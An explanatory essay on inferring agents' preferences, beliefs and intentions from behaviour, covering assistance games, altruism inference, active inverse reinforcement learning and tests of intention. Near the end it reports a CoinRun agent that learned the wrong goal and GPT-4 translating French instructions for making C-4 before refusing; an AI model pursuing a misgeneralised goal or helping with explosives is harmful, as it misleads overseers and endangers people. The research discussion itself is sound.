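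Such games were difficult to solve at first. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that is exponentially faster and does not require the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the person still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Researchers now mostly call these games *assistance games*. Earlier work had considered at most about ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10^400.

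### Is the person teaching?

A robot that expects people to teach it can draw stronger conclusions from what they do. If the walker's friend knows that she is showing him the way, her first step to the left makes him 99.8 per cent sure that she is heading for the left café, instead of 82 per cent. But if he assumes this when she is only going for coffee, he will be far too confident, because her step justifies only 82 per cent.

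Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, taking a teacher's actions literally or treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. They proved that the second is at least as bad in any game where the person and the robot have the same payoffs. The proof compares three pairs:

1. A teacher with a literal robot, which assumes that nobody is teaching. This pair does at least as well as the next one, because her teaching is aimed at such a robot and improves on simply doing the task.
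2. A person who isn't teaching with a literal robot. This pair does at least as well as the last one, because the literal robot's response is the best one to such a person.
3. A person who isn't teaching with a robot that expects teaching.

A robot that correctly expects teaching does at least as well as a literal one, so the proof does not show that robots should always be literal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a literal robot does badly. Two toy blocks are stacked, and a person and then a robot will each add one. The person wants either a low shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one beside it and one on top, added in either order.

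Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the low shape. If she does, she has to put her block at the side. But someone who wanted the tall shape would also do this half the time, so a literal robot raises its estimate only to 33 per cent and completes the tall shape, and she has no way to stop it. A robot that expects her to teach it assumes that anyone who wanted the tall shape would have made this clear by putting her block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the low shape.

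If the robot's 20 per cent is accurate and people make no mistakes, the robots build the wrong shape this often:

| | The person is teaching | The person is only building |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 20% | 20% |
| **Robot that expects teaching** | 0% | 40% |

The 40 per cent comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. In this example, the robot does better to expect teaching if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that a person who knows how such a robot interprets her can always get the shape she wants, which matters for keeping people in control of what robots do.

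Real teachers are less predictable than those in the table. Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference could have been chance. Only 70 per cent of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone doing the task. This explained part of the result, but the robot that expected teaching still did better in simulations with the same mixture of people, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

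A model that predicted people's actions better did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that such a model can even make inferences worse, because the actions it predicts better may be ones that already reveal the goal. Predicting how often people take those actions does not help interpret the ambiguous ones.

A robot could instead try to infer whether the person is teaching. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), an artificial learner watches a tutor pick up coloured balls, most of which are purple. If the tutor keeps avoiding purple balls, the learner concludes that it is being taught and that purple balls don't matter for the goal. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that learning to interpret demonstrations this way matters most when there are few of them. Both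 sides could also adapt. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to each learn a nearly optimal strategy through repeated interaction.

Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell whether someone is teaching. Someone who leaves the purple balls alone may be teaching that they don't matter, or she may dislike purple.

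## What further evidence can separate preferences from beliefs and mistakes?

Someone who avoids purple balls while a learner watches may be doing it for the learner. If she also avoids them when she is alone, she probably dislikes purple. An observer can therefore learn more by changing who else is present than by watching for longer, because this can change what the agent expects from others without changing what it wants. Economists rely on the same reasoning when they study how a firm reacts to its rival's rent, as do experimenters who pair a player with computers.

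### The same agent with different partners

Suppose Carla and Dan camp together on their hunting trips, and Carla often gathers wood in the evening for a fire the next morning. The observer uses the softmax rule to calculate from how often she does this that the fire is worth 1 to her in total. She may want to be warm herself, or she may want Dan to be warm.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such mixed motives with a simple model. Agent i has interests of its own, r_i, and puts a weight λ_i on the interests of the others. In a group of n agents, its reward is

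R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + [λ_i/(n − 1)] Σ r_k(s,a_k),

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. An agent with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average interest as about its own, and one with a negative λ gains when the others lose. If everybody's λ is −1, the game is zero-sum, and if everybody's λ is n − 1, they all want the same thing.

With one partner, the fire is worth r to Carla plus λ times what it is worth to the partner. Say it is worth 2 to Dan and 4 to Eva, a hunter who feels the cold more. Three different Carlas then behave identically with Dan:

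| What Carla wants | Worth of a fire to her, with Dan | Worth of a fire to her, with Eva |
|---|---|---|
| **Only her own warmth (r = 1, λ = 0)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Only her partner's warmth (r = 0, λ = 0.5)** | 1 | 2 |
| **Her own warmth and her partner's discomfort (r = 2, λ = −0.5)** | 1 | 0 |

If the observer sees Carla only with Dan, any value of λ fits her actions, because the observer can adjust r to match. The observer can determine both λ and r by also seeing her with Eva.

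In this example the observer already knew what the fire was worth to Dan and Eva. Usually the observer has to infer that too from their behaviour, which also mixes their own interests with their concern for others. Each agent therefore has to appear in at least two groups, which requires only one extra agent. With pairs, the observer watches Carla with Dan, Dan with Eva, and Carla with Eva. With groups of three, a fourth agent allows the groups 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 1-3-4. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the groups differ enough, the observer can recover every agent's λ exactly and every agent's own interests up to a constant that doesn't affect choices.

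Their condition for "enough" concerns the rank of a matrix. As Cao and colleagues found for a lone agent, one group leaves the value of every state free, so 10 states give 10 free numbers. A second group adds another 10, but the agent's own interests must be the same in both groups. The condition requires this constraint to settle 19 of the 20 numbers, leaving only the freedom to raise the value of every state by the same amount.

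The condition fails if Carla's partners behave so similarly that her actions have the same consequences with each of them. The observer would learn nothing from replacing Dan with someone who hunts exactly as he does. This could be a practical problem with AI agents, since copies of one model tend to act alike.

The theorem also needs a qualification, because in this model an agent can affect the others' interests only by changing the state they will be in later, as Carla does by gathering wood. In a game with one round and one state, there is no later state to change, so λ has no effect on anyone's choices. No set of groups could then reveal λ, even though the rank condition holds trivially.

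### Testing the method on random games and in a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several estimation methods on simulated agents. The best one first estimates how the agents behave, then favours rewards under which that behaviour is close to a noisy best response. In randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, four agents played in all four possible groups of three. The method's error in estimating λ was 0.024, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. With the same amount of data from a single group, that error was 0.352, and the error in estimating the agents' own interests was about seven times as large as with four groups.

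Another of their methods, which assumes that the agents are exactly in a noisy equilibrium, did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040). Since behaviour in one group is compatible with any λ, the one-group result probably depended heavily on the method's starting assumptions about which rewards are likely. The method was less reliable in games with four players.

The second test used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where cooks prepare and deliver meals together. Two of three chefs worked at a time. One cared about delivering meals, one about cooking them and one about both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' interests, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ they chose, from −8 to 8. They compared the remaining chef's payoff with what that chef would have got with a partner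 who knew everyone's true interests.

| Method | Error in λ | Error in own interests | Error in the chef's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best method, three pairs of chefs** | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| **Best method, one pair** | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| **MAMQL, an existing method, one pair** | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With data from three pairs, researchers could make the AI partner as kind or as hostile as they wanted, even though it had learned only from unfriendly chefs. With MAMQL, making the AI care more about its partner did not help the partner and sometimes made things worse. An agent that tries to promote someone's interests can act like an enemy if it is wrong about what those interests are. MAMQL differs from the best method in more than the number of pairs, so comparing the first two rows is the fairest way to measure what the extra pairs contributed.

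The simulated agents satisfied the model's assumptions, but real people might not. The model assumes that agents know each other's interests, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who are familiar with one another. It also assumes that an agent's λ is the same towards everyone and that its own interests depend only on the state and its own action. The theory further requires the agents to be in a noisy equilibrium, with the same amount of noise for everyone.

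An observer can misread Carla's preferences if she has favourites. Suppose she wants a fire for herself (r = 1), doesn't care about Dan, and gives Eva's interests a weight of 0.25. A fire is then worth 1 to her with Dan and 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 with Eva. An observer who assumes λ is the same for Dan and Eva will conclude that she doesn't want a fire herself and gathers wood only for others. The observer would make a similar mistake if Carla overestimated how cold Eva gets, or expected Eva to return the favour. Asking Carla what she thinks the fire is worth to Eva would help detect the overestimate.

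### The same agent in different surroundings

A new partner is informative because it changes what an agent's actions lead to. A change in the physical surroundings can do the same for a lone agent. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine a lone agent's reward up to a constant, if the observer knows the noise and the discount factor. Two different discount factors in one environment also determine it, under a similar condition. If the woman who walks through the park to the station keeps taking that walk after the station closes, she was not taking it to catch the train. But she may not have heard about the closure on the first morning, so the observer has to wait until she knows.

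Some environments reveal much more about an agent's preferences than others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the agent's next environment, picking the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested this on 100 small mazes where an agent could reach up to three goals. The rewards inferred from 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen this way were as useful as those inferred from 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn.

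The method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it likes all the ordinary squares equally.

If none of the available environments tests some part of the reward, the observer cannot learn that part however well it chooses among them, and its predictions may be wrong wherever that part matters. Villin and colleagues prove that this error remains however many demonstrations the observer collects. They assume that the agent's reward is the same in every environment. That may not hold for people, since someone who takes up running while the station is closed may come to like the park.

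### Guaranteeing the outcome

An observer who suspects that an agent is acting to bring about some outcome can test this more directly by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent still acts. A gardener who wants her plants to grow will stop watering them if they are sure to grow anyway.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for it once that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys his neighbour's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would do it, because he would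 still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Sometimes an agent acts to bring about several outcomes, none of which would be reason enough alone. For example, a woman may give to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make her keep her money if they were all guaranteed whether or not she gave. They acknowledge that checking every possible set is infeasible in practice.

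The test could show whether Carla is trying to teach Dan. Suppose she knows he is hunting hares today, and she goes after the stag alone. She may want to persuade him to join her on later days, or she may enjoy the chase. To separate these motives, Dan could credibly promise to hunt stag from tomorrow on, whatever she does today. If she then sets her hare traps instead, she had been hunting stag alone to persuade him.

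The observer doesn't need to know how much Carla values anything. Ward and colleagues prove that a purely behavioural version of the test agrees with their definition, provided the agent acts in the best way under every such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They apply it to agents in CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In earlier research, one agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did stop for the coin.

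Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" without prompting, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". In another case, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that it had been trying to get the user to seek help.

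A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, and stopped because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have believed the French text was about C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. The added sentence was supposed to change only what the user knew, but it probably also changed GPT-4's beliefs or priorities.

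Ward and colleagues conclude that the test works only if the agent adapts reliably to changes and the observer's picture of what causes what matches the agent's. The first condition matters when the agent doesn't change its behaviour. If Carla still hunts stag after Dan's promise, she may enjoy the chase, or she may not have believed him. The behavioural definition is also very broad. Even a thermostat passes the test, because it stops heating when the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues think that the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to speak of intention.

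Some outcomes are also impossible to guarantee, such as Elizabeth's free acceptance of Darcy.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

An observer may have to rely on an agent before any of these tests are possible. The observer does not always need a full account of the agent's preferences, because some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the agent's observed behaviour, as Rawat and Rust note. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can predict when the agent's beliefs are in doubt. Their main results assume that the observer knows what the agent wants, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

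Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Patients come in five equally common kinds, of which two have good blood pressure and three do not. Both the system and the observer know these results:

| | Recover, of the two kinds with good blood pressure | Recover, of the three kinds with poor blood pressure |
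|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 1 | 1 |
| **Treatment B** | 2 | 1 |

Now the system has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The two kinds who had it already will respond as before. But nobody has seen how the other three respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. Treatment A may therefore cure anywhere from one to four of the five kinds, and treatment B from two to five. The difference in recovery rates, B minus A, lies between

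(2 − 4)/5 = −0.4 and (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

B is the better choice if the three kinds will now respond like the other two, which is the obvious guess. They may not, because good blood pressure may only have been a sign of something else that helped, such as healthy habits. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that agree with everything the system has seen. Under one, B cures four kinds and A only one; under the other, A cures four and B only two. The observer cannot tell which beliefs the system holds, so cannot rule out either treatment.

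Past behaviour has still narrowed the possibilities, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1. It would narrow them more if the new situation were more familiar. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and that all of these patients recovered with B and half with A. Treatment B would then cure at least 90 per cent of patients taking the drug, and A at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

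At the other extreme, if a condition has never occurred, past behaviour rules nothing out. For example, if Omar has never faced a rival who had to keep her prices unchanged, his past behaviour is no guide to whether he would open a bakery after a ban on price wars. The same is true if the agent learns that its surroundings have changed but not how they have changed. Observing the agent in several environments where its beliefs are correct makes predictions more precise, for much the same reason that varied environments help to identify rewards.

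When Bellot and colleagues slightly relax their assumptions about the system's beliefs or goals, the observer's range becomes wider but is still informative. If the system's beliefs about past cases may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, the lowest possible value of B minus A falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system instead pursues its own idea of health, and at least 90 per cent of the patients who really recover are healthy by that definition, the guaranteed lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to recovery, the limit returns to −1.

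Some beliefs cannot be inferred from decisions even when all the original assumptions hold. For example, no record of decisions can show whether the system believes that a patient would have done equally well had she belonged to another social group. Any record is compatible with the system believing that group membership makes no difference or that it makes a large one.

### How people read each other

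People seem to infer others' preferences without guaranteed outcomes or carefully chosen partners. They can often tell within seconds whether one stranger is helping another or getting in the way, and studies suggest that babies can do this from about six months. If behaviour is so ambiguous, this ability needs an explanation.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, explain it with a model that people could be using. They made short films in which a small figure and a large one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. In the model, the small figure wants to reach one of these objects. The large one may want an object too, or it may want to help or hinder the small one. Its reward for helping or hindering is

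ρ × (the small figure's expected reward) − (the cost of moving),

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. This resembles Villin and Dimitrakakis's λ. Both figures follow the softmax rule, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to work out which goals best explain their movements.

In one film, the large figure passes over the flower and the tree, so at first it could want either one. Then it moves away and blocks the small figure's path. A figure that wanted the flower would have stayed on it, so the best explanation becomes that the large figure is trying to hinder the small one.

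Twenty adults watched 24 such films, stopping at four points in each to say what the large figure wanted. Ullman and colleagues compared their answers with the model and with a simpler alternative, which used ten visual cues such as the distance between the figures. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the adults:

| | Goal-based model | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| **All judgements** | 0.83 | 0.77 |
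| **Judgements about helping** | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| **Judgements about hindering** | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| **Judgements after the whole film** | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cues were slightly better at predicting when people would say that the large figure wanted the flower or the tree. But they often could not distinguish helping from hindering, and they did badly on new kinds of film. After Ullman and colleagues fitted the cues to films without a movable boulder, the correlation for films with one was only 0.42. A push, a cleared path and a step aside look quite different, but they all bring the small figure closer to its goal.

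The model resolves the ambiguity because Ullman and colleagues built many assumptions into it. It allows only four goals for the large figure and initially gives them equal probability. It also assumes that both figures know the maze and move fairly efficiently, and that the large one understands the small one's plans. An observer who allowed for a confused helper, or for a figure that likes walking in circles, would be much less certain.

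People also make assumptions that the model leaves out. In one film, the small figure is close to the flower when the large one pushes it a step nearer and then goes to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model, it was not strong evidence, because the small figure hardly needed the push and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues point out that people also help others pursue goals even when success is unlikely, which makes little sense under the model.

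Ullman and colleagues' experiment measured how well the model agreed with people about the figures' goals. It could not test whether people were right, because the figures were shapes on a screen that moved as the researchers had designed and had no goals of their own.

### Shared assumptions

People readily agree on how to interpret one another's behaviour. Almost everyone accepts that somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, or that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that people agree because they judge one another with similar mental machinery, and use much the same machinery to judge themselves. So when one person judges what another wants, a third person would tend to agree, and so would the person being judged.

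Armstrong proposes treating this agreement as a further normative assumption, namely that one human's model of another is informative about the other's preferences and rationality. This assumption supplies information that behaviour alone cannot, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

People who agree can still be wrong, since they may share a mistaken assumption. The Dutch proposers in the ultimatum game, for example, badly underestimated how many of their compatriots would accept a nearly equal offer. Shared assumptions seem more reliable about anger and drunkenness than about how a stranger will respond to an unfamiliar bargain.

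It is much less clear that the assumptions apply to nonhuman agents. Armstrong's example is anchoring, where hearing an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay for something. In humans we call this a bias, because we can't imagine caring about the number. Another kind of agent might really prefer to pay an amount close to the last number it heard, and could behave in exactly the same way. Armstrong adds that researchers often apply human standards without noticing, by adjusting a model until the agent seems to behave sensibly. This can be reasonable, but the researcher is then assuming that the human standard fits the agent, rather than finding that it does.

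Such an assumption can fail for pricing programs. When a program cuts its price in a way that would look like retaliation from a shopkeeper, it may only be returning to a price it learned early in training.

Language models are more familiar to us than pricing programs because they learn from text in which people explain themselves and each other. A person can follow GPT-4's hints about a yellow fruit without any theory. This familiarity is a reason to consider the human interpretation first, but we still need to test it. The C-4 case looks sinister if we imagine a person who happily explains explosives to beginners and refuses to discuss them with experts, but that interpretation is probably wrong.

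For an artificial agent, knowledge of how it was trained can partly replace the assumptions that people share. Knowing what the training left untested is more useful than knowing what goal the designers rewarded, because the rewarded goal is not a safe guide by itself. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the end of the level. Someone who knew that the coin had always been at the far right during training would have realized that the agent could have learned either goal, and would have moved the coin to test which one it had learned.
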